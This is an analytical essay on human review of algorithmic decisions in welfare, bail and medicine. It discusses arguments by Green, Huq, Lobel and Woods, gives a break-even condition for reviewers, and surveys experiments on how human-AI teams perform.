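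In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the way people describe human review. By analogy with greenwashing, they use "humanwashing" for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing the system's possible downsides. They attribute part of the confusion to the word "loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and sends instructions back, so a human in that loop can steer the machine. In an office, being "in the loop" usually means that colleagues keep you informed and don't expect you to do anything. A vendor can use the phrase to suggest that a reviewer has control when the reviewer is only kept informed.

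Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether any research shows it. These are good questions to put to a vendor. But Wilson and colleagues also say that a human with no evident effect is probably a case of humanwashing. That goes too far, because a reviewer may be doing good work that nobody has studied.

In their Verfassungsblog essay, Schwemer and Koivisto also worry that EU law provides the appearance of oversight without the substance. They suspect that lawmakers trust human reviewers because human flaws are familiar. That trust could protect bad practices simply because people carry them out, and lead lawmakers to overlook automation that would do better. Like Green, Schwemer and Koivisto want officials to be more suspicious of algorithms, but they also want them to be more suspicious of people.

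### What would show that the assurance is false

A defender of mandates can reply that even a poorly enforced rule may deter the worst uses. An agency that wants to refuse claims without human review must either find a legal ground for doing so or hire a reviewer. Its lawyers may warn that a court could reject a token reviewer. If the agency goes ahead anyway, the people it refuses have a legal argument they would otherwise lack. Clyde, who thinks the GDPR's rule fails, still calls it a strong attempt to protect citizens.

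False assurance is also a claim about institutions, and there is little direct evidence for it. To establish it, Green would need to show that agencies adopted bad systems they would have rejected without the promise of review. The policy documents Green collected show officials and vendors using human review to defend their systems, but they don't show what those officials would have done without that defence. An agency may have chosen a system to save money and thought of the reviewers afterwards.

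Loomis is better evidence, because the court said that letting a score determine the sentence would raise due process problems. The judge's discretion was therefore a condition of the court's approval, although this is only one ruling. Engel and Grgić-Hlača come closest to measuring false assurance, since they tested warnings that a court had relied on as a safeguard. But they measured how the warnings affected people making decisions, not whether the court would have rejected COMPAS without them. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and observation of reviewers at work, which could show how often reviewers have no real influence on decisions, but not whether their presence persuaded anyone to buy the system.

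Researchers could test the argument more directly by describing the same flawed system to many officials, telling a random half that staff will review its decisions, and comparing how many in each group approve it. They could also check whether agencies buy riskier systems after a mandate takes effect. The same studies would help test the claim that weak rules deter bad uses, which currently has no better support.

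The evidence gives officials good reason not to count a human reviewer as a safeguard until someone has tested what the reviewer does. It doesn't show that repealing mandates would lead agencies to adopt fewer bad systems. Green would pair repeal with a requirement that agencies justify a system before using it. Without some such requirement, repeal would remove the reviewer without making the agency head accountable.

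## A right to a better decision instead of a human one

Green doubts that people can check algorithms and wants agencies to adopt fewer of them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq shares this doubt but argues that people whom the state jails or refuses a benefit have no general right to a human decision, though they may have a right to one made by a good machine.

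Huq considers only decisions that a machine could plausibly make. These are decisions, such as those on welfare claims and bail, that officials make in large numbers and for which good records of past cases exist. People choose the data and the goal for every such machine, so no decision is made without human involvement. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have a person step in after the machine has dealt with the case, and Huq asks what could justify such a right.

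The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person investigated the result.

### Four possible grounds

Accuracy is one possible ground for a right to a human decision. Huq reads American due process law as promising an acceptable rate of error across all cases, rather than a correct result in each. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. By that standard, accuracy supports such a right only if people make fewer errors overall than machines, and Huq thinks people usually make more at tasks that both can do. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human decisions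 that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

People may also want to take part in a decision whatever the result. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) describes a related practical risk that if people think only a human can give them a fair hearing, machine judges could make them less willing to obey the law. Huq suspects that the need for a human listener comes from present habits, which the next generation may not share.

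Huq also doesn't accept that a human hearing is always more dignified. An overworked official may judge a claimant's failings in a few minutes, in front of others, and may simply dislike the claimant. Some people would rather deal with a machine. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument and mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. Disputes over purchases are a weak test of dignity, but the example does show that people don't always mind the absence of a human. Huq's argument is still compatible with letting each claimant choose.

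Taylor's story suggests a more practical reason for involving people, who often have information the machine lacks. Huq replies that a reviewer who listens to Taylor will also listen to applicants who don't deserve the benefit, and will make new mistakes. Huq has the same doubt even about appeals that only refused applicants can bring. Huq also argues that new reasons are often irrelevant because the law settles which facts count. A driver can't escape a 50-mile-an-hour limit by explaining that the road was empty. If the machine does leave out something important, Huq would rather the agency fix the problem for everyone than correct one applicant's decision.

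The point about speed limits doesn't apply to Taylor. The check relied on flawed records, so she had no new kind of reason to offer. The same is true of the benefit applicant whose lost job still appears in an employment database. Whether someone has a job is the sort of fact that a benefit rule lists, and the applicant only wants the agency to get it right. Correcting the database would help later applicants, but the agency has already refused this one.

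Huq answers that a mistaken decision is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, and that the question is whether the system behind it was flawed. Anyone who thinks an agency that knows of a mistake owes the applicant a correct decision will want some remedy for Taylor, though it does not have to be routine review of every claim.

Another objection to machine decisions is that people expect the state to give reasons when it coerces them. Huq points out that the state often gives none, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. A machine's designers have reasons for the goal and data they choose, and they fix those choices before any particular case arises. This protects people from an official's whims, but a rejected applicant has no reasoning to challenge unless the agency also explains how those choices led to the refusal.

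Machines also judge people partly by what similar people have done. Huq replies that human judges generalise too, and that a machine can consider individual details, but concedes one weakness, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have noticed another colour, while the owner would have guessed blue either way. If the state punishes people on evidence like the owner's, behaving well doesn't protect them, so the punishment no longer deters.

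Huq thinks this can't support a general right, because deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and because most government tools make predictions instead of assigning blame. But some tools do assign blame, such as software that labels a claimant a fraudster because people with similar records committed fraud. That label is a finding about the past, and an innocent claimant has an interest in not being blamed for what others did. So the example supports requiring evidence about the particular claimant, although a machine might be able to gather it.

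The last ground is that human decisions may benefit society as well as the individual. They slow the state down, which could be welcome if the alternative were drones that kill without anyone's approval. They may also keep legal rules open to change, guard against blind faith in machines, or restrain the organisations that own the data. Huq takes these benefits seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor way to get them, because it relies on scattered and often vulnerable people to invoke it. Regular audits, for example, could guard against blind faith without waiting for anyone to complain. This argument is good against an individual right but weaker against a mandate for routine review, which applies whether or not anybody invokes it.

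### What "well-calibrated" means

Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq offers the idea tentatively and says it needs more work.

Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean that predicted risks match what happens. If a calibrated tool gives each defendant in a group a 10% risk of missing their court date, about 10% of the group will miss it. Suppose a bail tool gives every defendant a risk of either 10% or 50%, and the court treats those at 50% as high-risk. The table shows what would happen if the court released them all.

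| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants given a 10% risk | 50, of whom 5 miss court | 80, of whom 8 miss court |
| Defendants given a 50% risk | 50, of whom 25 miss court | 20, of whom 10 miss court |
| Defendants who attend court | 70 | 82 |
| Those who attend despite a high-risk label | 25 (36% of the 70) | 10 (12% of the 82) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Yet among defendants who would have come to court, those in group A are about three times as likely to be labelled high-risk. By another measure the groups are equal: half of the people labelled high-risk in each group come to court. Huq notes that a tool can't equalise all the common measures of false positives at once. This is true whenever the groups miss court at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. Replacing the tool with a judge would not remove the conflict, since a judge's predictions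 are imperfect too.

A calibrated tool can also be useless. In the example, 48 of the 200 defendants miss court. A tool that assigned everyone a 24% risk of missing court would be calibrated for the defendants as a whole, but the judge could not use it to identify which of them were likely to attend.

So neither meaning of "well-calibrated" determines how many errors are acceptable, or whether they may affect one group more than others. Industry standards are a weak test if vendors write them. A defendant would also have to show that the tool was flawed, which is difficult when the developer keeps its method secret, as in Loomis's case.

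Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for a decision when there is too little data or nothing well defined to predict. Critics of software that evaluates teachers, for example, say that nobody has a good measure of what a teacher contributes. Machines are also unsuitable when a decision has a moral component, which in Huq's view is true of much of what courts decide in civil and criminal cases. These exceptions are large, and much of the disagreement with Huq is about which decisions they cover.

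### From a right to a duty to automate

Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review that people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, already does. Lobel argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, that institutions should have a duty to use it, and that the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. Lobel complains that legislators ask how risky a machine is without asking the same about the people it would replace, and proposes six comparisons:

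- **Performance:** which is more accurate, consistent, safe and fast at present?
- **Scale and access:** which can serve more people?
- **Opacity:** whose decisions are easier to explain?
- **Traceability:** whose failures are easier to detect?
- **Improvement:** which is likely to get better?
- **Liability:** who is legally responsible when something goes wrong?

Comparisons like these can prevent obvious mistakes, such as a benefits agency rejecting software because it wrongly refuses 3% of claims when the agency's own staff wrongly refuse 6%. But Lobel doesn't say what to do when the comparisons conflict, for example if the software makes fewer errors but can't explain its decisions. A legal duty to automate would need a rule for this, because an agency that weighed the comparisons wrongly would be breaking the law.

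Some of Lobel's evidence also does not show that people should be taken out of the loop. Lobel includes child welfare among the fields where the law should require automation, but cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' abilities and did not replace the caseworkers. Another example, scanning government documents so that the public can search them, hardly involves decisions about individuals.

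Lobel's most striking example is aviation. Lobel calls autopilot the industry's "gold standard" in harsh weather and says international rules already take humans out of the loop in the riskiest conditions. Lobel says one such rule, Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums, lets planes fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and they are using autopilot.

If that is right, regulators are willing to require automation for a task that machines do better. But the rule doesn't remove the pilots. By Lobel's own account, they train for these conditions and give up the controls when they occur. Woods, who is also enthusiastic about automation, says in *Robophobia* that all automated systems in Airbus planes have a human override. Woods thinks this mix of human and automated control contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and that automation has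 made some pilots complacent, but that the overall safety gains far outweigh these risks. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for requiring automation while keeping a person who can take over, which is the resilience role, but a poor one for removing people. Keeping a plane at its assigned altitude also has an agreed right answer, unlike many decisions about people.

Woods uses "robophobia" to mean a bias against machines that make decisions. In some studies Woods cites, patients preferred a human provider even after learning that the human was less effective. Woods would not always let people act on this preference, because the consequences often fall on others. For example, Woods imagines a man who distrusts machines, takes his child to a human doctor who is less successful than a machine, and insists on driving himself when a self-driving car would be safer for everyone else on the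 road.

One of Woods's remedies is to switch the default. Courts, for instance, might use algorithms to decide bail unless there was a compelling due process argument against it. Under the heading "Banning Humans from the Loop", Woods also raises the more radical option of a ban as a serious question, without settling where it should apply. Woods argues that a machine may sometimes be safer than a person, while a person working with a machine is less safe than either alone, because people tend to trust or overrule the machine in the wrong cases. If the machine isn't ready to work alone, the same ranking could also justify banning the partly automated system and leaving the decision to a person.

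Woods would even consider using some machines that are worse than people now, provided they are likely to become better soon. Woods's example is a self-driving car that is 20% worse than a human driver but improving quickly. Road deaths might fall in the long run, but the people the car injured in the meantime would not be the ones to benefit.

### If machines become more accurate

Woods treats the preference for human deciders as an error of judgment. Whether it is an error depends on whether decision-makers owe people anything besides a good result. We can identify which defences of human judgment rely on accuracy by imagining that machines have become better than people at predicting everything an agency can measure.

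Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people and machines decide so differently that automating a decision changes what the decision is about. Automated decisions tend to give more weight to what is easy to count. A law school might program an algorithm to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a well-paid job. The algorithm could then overlook people who want to become journalists or work for low pay in the public interest.

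Better machines would weaken part of this objection. Language models can now read letters and medical reports, so a machine can use many facts that nobody has turned into numbers. But even if the law school's algorithm predicted bar results better than its staff did, the staff could still argue that the school should care about other things, because greater accuracy doesn't show that bar results are the right target.

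Sentencing is the clearest example, and better predictions wouldn't remove the difficulties. Solove and Matsumi point out that whether someone committed a crime can have a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be may not, because that depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate the risk of reoffending, but it can't settle how much that risk should count. The risk also depends partly on the sentence, since prison can change how likely someone is to reoffend. Solove and Matsumi add that emotions can help people recognise what matters in a moral decision.

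Huq agrees with Solove and Matsumi that machines should not make moral judgments, and they quote Huq on the point. The three differ over how many decisions involve such a judgment. Bail requires more than a prediction, because somebody has to decide how much risk justifies keeping a person in jail. A legislature could set that threshold once and let a machine apply it. So under the moral objection, people must always choose the values, but a person has to decide each case only when the right choice depends on details that nobody could settle in advance.

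Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. Jurors know that they could one day be defendants, whereas a machine never could. They say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. This defence of human judgment doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes, so it is meant to hold even if machines become better at judging.

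Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. If its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear, a machine with no interests of its own might not need that restraint, and the legislators who wrote its rules could still be subject to them. But if people are entitled to judgment by their equals for its own sake, a machine can't provide it. The argument therefore holds against more accurate AI judges only for someone who values role reversal in itself or doubts that its benefits are available in any other way.

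Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But prisoners, who have no right to a pardon, could still reasonably object if the state abolished the power to grant one. A hurried reviewer who approves a machine's decisions, however, offers little mercy and hardly judges anyone. Mercy and role reversal are therefore better reasons for having people make some decisions themselves, especially in criminal trials, than for having them check a machine's work.

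In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly argues that predictive algorithms in court conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in a population. More accurate predictions would still rely on such patterns, so they would not meet this objection.

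Human review doesn't guarantee individual justice, because a case handler who has read a thousand claims will probably compare the next one with them too. Binns also recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that some people may get more of it than others if humans judge only some cases. Human review may also be less accurate. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 benefit claims and careful handlers wrongly refuse 50. An agency that chose the handlers for the sake of individual justice would wrongly refuse 30 more people for every 1,000 claims, and those people might reasonably prefer the money to individual justice. In sentencing, the difference in accuracy is much harder to calculate because people disagree about which sentences are wrong.

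## Whether adding a reviewer makes decisions more accurate and consistent

Software may decide claims better than an agency's staff, but staff who check its decisions might do better than either alone. Whether they do depends on how many of the software's mistakes they fix and how many new ones they make.

### The break-even condition

Call the system's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* and the reviewer's false override rate *f*. After review, some decisions are wrong because the reviewer missed a system error. These make up e(1 − c) of all decisions. Others are wrong because the reviewer changed a correct output, and these make up (1 − e)f. So:

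error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review improves accuracy only if this is less than e. In other words, the errors fixed, ec, must outnumber the errors added, (1 − e)f. Dividing both by ef gives:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to change a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one.

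Suppose a benefits system gets 5% of claims wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. In 2,000 claims, the system makes 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 40 of them but adds 57 (3% of 1,900), so 117 claims (5.85%) end up wrong, 17 more than without review. At this error rate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one, and this reviewer is only about 13 times as likely.

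The table shows what the same reviewer does to better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | Error rate after this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.57% |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer more than triples the errors. The table holds the reviewer's two rates constant, but they may change as the system improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and staff who rarely see an error may stop looking for them.

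For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 40 of 97 are. An agency can therefore check whether review is helping by re-examining the cases its staff changed, without working out how often the system is wrong.

The condition is also a problem for the idea that reviewers should reach an independent view. A reviewer who decides every case afresh and always imposes the result has a catch rate equal to their own accuracy and a false override rate equal to their own error rate. They improve on the system only if they are more accurate than it is. A handler who is right 90% of the time would double the error rate of the system in the example. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help, but only if they know when to defer to it.

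### Errors that do unequal harm

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does two. If the 40 errors the reviewer fixed were all refusals and the 57 new ones were all payments, review prevents 80 units of harm and causes 57, so it reduces total harm even though it increases the number of wrong decisions. If the reviewer fixed wrongful payments and added wrongful refusals, review prevents 40 units and causes 114.

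In general, the required ratio must be multiplied by the average harm of the errors added, divided by the average harm of the errors fixed. The required ratio of 19 falls to 9.5, which this reviewer meets, if the added errors are half as harmful as the fixed ones, and rises to 38 if they are twice as harmful. An agency could try to keep the added errors less harmful by having staff review only refusals, since the only error they could then add is paying someone who isn't entitled. People who agree on all the error rates can still disagree about whether review is worthwhile if they disagree about how harmful each error is.

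### Experiments with AI alone and AI plus a person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a mandate would require.

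Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, which is conventionally considered a small effect. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone, and beat the people by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, which is the situation of an agency that buys a system because it outperforms the staff, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

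One experiment in the collection shows the difference. For each task, it used the same type of participants, the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the required ratio was about 2.7 in each. Participants easily exceeded it with birds but fell short with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Showing participants an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, had no significant effect on whether the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone.

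These experiments mostly predate current language models, so in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse newer studies, all of which used generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because few researchers tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

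The 2024 results don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The 0.54 is a loss compared with the AI alone, so a better AI raises the standard of comparison. Participants looking for fake reviews did much better with the AI than without it (69% against 55%). An agency that replaces a weak system with a strong one and keeps human review may well make fewer errors than before, though more than it would without the review.

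The comparison with "the better of the two" is also a strict test, because the researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, while an agency has to choose in advance. Such broad averages are a poor guide to any particular office, since results varied enormously between experiments and many of the participants were students or online workers with no training in the task.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied how people use the power to adjust an output. They asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using a short profile of each pupil. Participants learned that a statistical model and another person were equally accurate on average, then chose which of the two would provide their estimates. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

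Participants who could make changes chose the model 7 percentage points more often than those who could not, but their changes made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. If large errors do the most harm, these were the estimates that most needed correcting. However, the participants knew little about American schools and got no feedback. In a blog post about the study, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is and whether the reviewer can see the information the system used.

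The rise in uptake also matters. If staff or the public would reject a good system unless a person could overrule it, the realistic alternative to reviewed AI is no AI, and the human-AI pairs in both large analyses did well compared with that alternative.

### Doctors checking a system that fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported a trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings each, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

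In the first block, the physicians were right 81.45% of the time, which was worse than the AI. They must have misclassified at least 9.5% of the recordings that the AI got right, whatever they did with the one it got wrong. At an AI error rate of 10%, physicians who caught every error would still have had to wrongly override fewer than about 11% of its correct answers to do better than the AI alone.

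In the last block, every AI output was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy was the share of errors they caught, 58.33%. But in each of the last three blocks, they did worse than physicians who had not yet seen the AI's answer, so by then both the AI and the physicians' attempts to check it were reducing accuracy. Only six of the 48 physicians said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had got worse.

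Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which is often suggested as a way to prevent automation bias. Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block this group did worse than the other (52.08% against 64.58%). Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell as the AI deteriorated, although those answers were no less accurate than before.

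The trial was small and artificial. The physicians had no patient in front of them, and the blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two faults. A hospital's AI is unlikely to fall from 90% to zero in 40 cases, but a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

Experience seems to help. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. If a wrong rating after a correct suggestion counts as a false override, the published figures give the following ratios.

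| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Ratio c/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 |

With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the ratio has to exceed 2.3. Only the very experienced radiologists achieved this, and they would have fallen short if the system had been wrong only one time in ten. The less experienced ones rated mammograms well when the suggestion was right, but mostly followed it when it was wrong. Inexperienced doctors may also benefit most from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and concludes that this group gains the most from correct alerts but can also be harmed the most by incorrect ones.

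In most of these studies, reviewers had little information beyond what the AI had. The Allegheny County hotline staff who saw faulty scores could open the underlying records, which may be why they did comparatively well.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

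A judge may depart from the tool because they prefer to release more or fewer people than it would, or because they disagree with it about which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the disagreement about risk, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest.

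The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimated their behaviour by using the fact that the court assigns judges almost at random. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would detain, and the behaviour of those defendants suggests how similar defendants who were detained would have behaved.

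On this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. All the judges had the same report on the defendant, but the better ones seem to have made better use of information the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

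This is strong evidence that discretion can lower accuracy in ordinary use. But judges generally decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely asked the defendant anything. Supporters of better review could fairly say that these judges had no chance to get information the algorithm lacked. The best judges worked under the same conditions, though, so those conditions can't explain the whole difference.

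### Where the algorithm did not beat the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides evidence to the contrary. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. In each case, a judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a random half of the cases.

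The researchers counted two kinds of error. The first was requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, and the second was giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested again. They could not observe the first kind, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But the two groups contained much the same mix of people, so the researchers could calculate the difference in errors by comparing how many people in each group got a signature bond and then did or did not misbehave. No group had its bail set by the tool alone, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits on the tool's error rate.

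Giving the judge the tool's recommendation did not significantly change accuracy. Letting the tool decide alone would have made decisions worse, because it would have required cash from significantly more people who would have behaved, without catching significantly more of those who wouldn't.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested how the comparison between judge and tool changes with the harm assigned to each error. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly doing without it. For new violent crimes, the threshold was only 0.35. Below those values the result was unclear. The data did not favour the tool alone at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

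They also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the same cases from the information the tool uses. It was harsher than the judge too and made more errors. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could do now.

The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic results are compatible because the two studies tested different things. In the cases that the Dane County judge decided without the tool, the judge demanded cash in 25% and the tool would have recommended it in 37%. Only about 5% of all the people in the trial were later arrested for a violent crime, so a rule that demands cash from more than a third of them will nearly always make many needless demands. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a tool's overall strictness did not affect their comparison. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends bail too readily could therefore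 do better than judges in their study and worse than the judge in Wisconsin.

Which comparison is better depends on what a mandate is meant to do. Without review, people arrested in Dane County would have faced the tool at its existing strictness. The judge protected many of them from that, which is a real benefit. But the county could have made the tool more lenient for everyone. If that had closed the gap, the case for a judge in every hearing would be weaker. The published results can't show whether it would have, and they come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases.

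A newer trial by some of the same researchers shows that results depend heavily on the local setting. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of the cases they decided without it, they demanded cash although the tool would have recommended release, while the opposite happened in only 5%. When judges saw the recommendation, they demanded cash against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of cases.

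Whether the tool improved these decisions depends on how harmful cash bail is. The more harm Imai and colleagues assigned to it, the more the results favoured judges who had the tool over those who didn't. Imai and colleagues also object to judging bail by risk alone. Two defendants may be equally likely to reoffend if released, but bail might prevent only one of them from doing so. A score that predicts only what happens after release doesn't capture this difference, and neither does an accuracy test based on that prediction.

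The Utah study shows that the same tool can be too harsh for one court and more lenient than another. Because it compares judges with and without the tool, it doesn't show whether the tool should decide alone. The estimate from the Colorado child-protection trial, in which staff and the tool alone did about equally well, is also consistent with that answer varying from place to place.

Reviewers' error rates also depend on what the system recommends. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that judges have less to fear if a defendant reoffends when they followed a recommendation. The effect across all cases is smaller. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI has so far had modest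 effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they would have anyway, giving them a tool does little good or harm, and the larger question is whether the judge or the tool should decide.

### Consistency between reviewers

A reviewer can leave accuracy unchanged and still make decisions less consistent. Suppose software refuses 1,000 similar benefit claims. One reviewer checks half of them and reverses 4% of the refusals, while another checks the rest and reverses 24%. If half of each reviewer's reversals are correct, the total number of errors stays the same. But applicants assigned to the second reviewer are six times as likely to have their refusal reversed, for reasons unrelated to their claims.

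Without reviewers, the software would have treated these claimants alike, provided it gives the same answer to the same facts. Language models don't always do this, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to set theirs to return the same output whenever it received the same prompt. Consistency also has limited value by itself. A system with a faulty employment database will consistently refuse people who have lost their jobs, and it will refuse them just as consistently if a reviewer approves all its decisions.

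The bail data suggest that comparing reviewers' override rates can fail to reveal inconsistency between them. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it at similar rates, in similar parts of the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in which of those defendants they chose to override it for. An agency would learn more by giving the same files to several reviewers and comparing their answers.

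The same reviewer can also treat similar cases differently from one week to the next. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of a different person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their decisions became harsher but no better at preventing misconduct. A separate study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed.

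Those differences are indefensible, but a handler can also have good reason to decide differently on two claims that the software classes as alike. If one applicant attached a dismissal letter and the other didn't, a handler who grants only the first claim is treating different cases differently, as the law intends. Green describes this as a long-standing dilemma for officials, who must follow the same rules for everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances.

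One way to tell whether an override reflects error or justified attention is to ask whether the reason for it would apply whoever the reviewer was. The dismissal letter passes this test because the benefit rules make it relevant to the claim, so any handler who read it should reach the same result. The violent crime that somebody else committed last week fails. An out-of-state address also fails if the reviewer treats it as a strong sign of risk, as the weaker bail judges did, when it predicts little. The test works only if reviewers record their real reasons.

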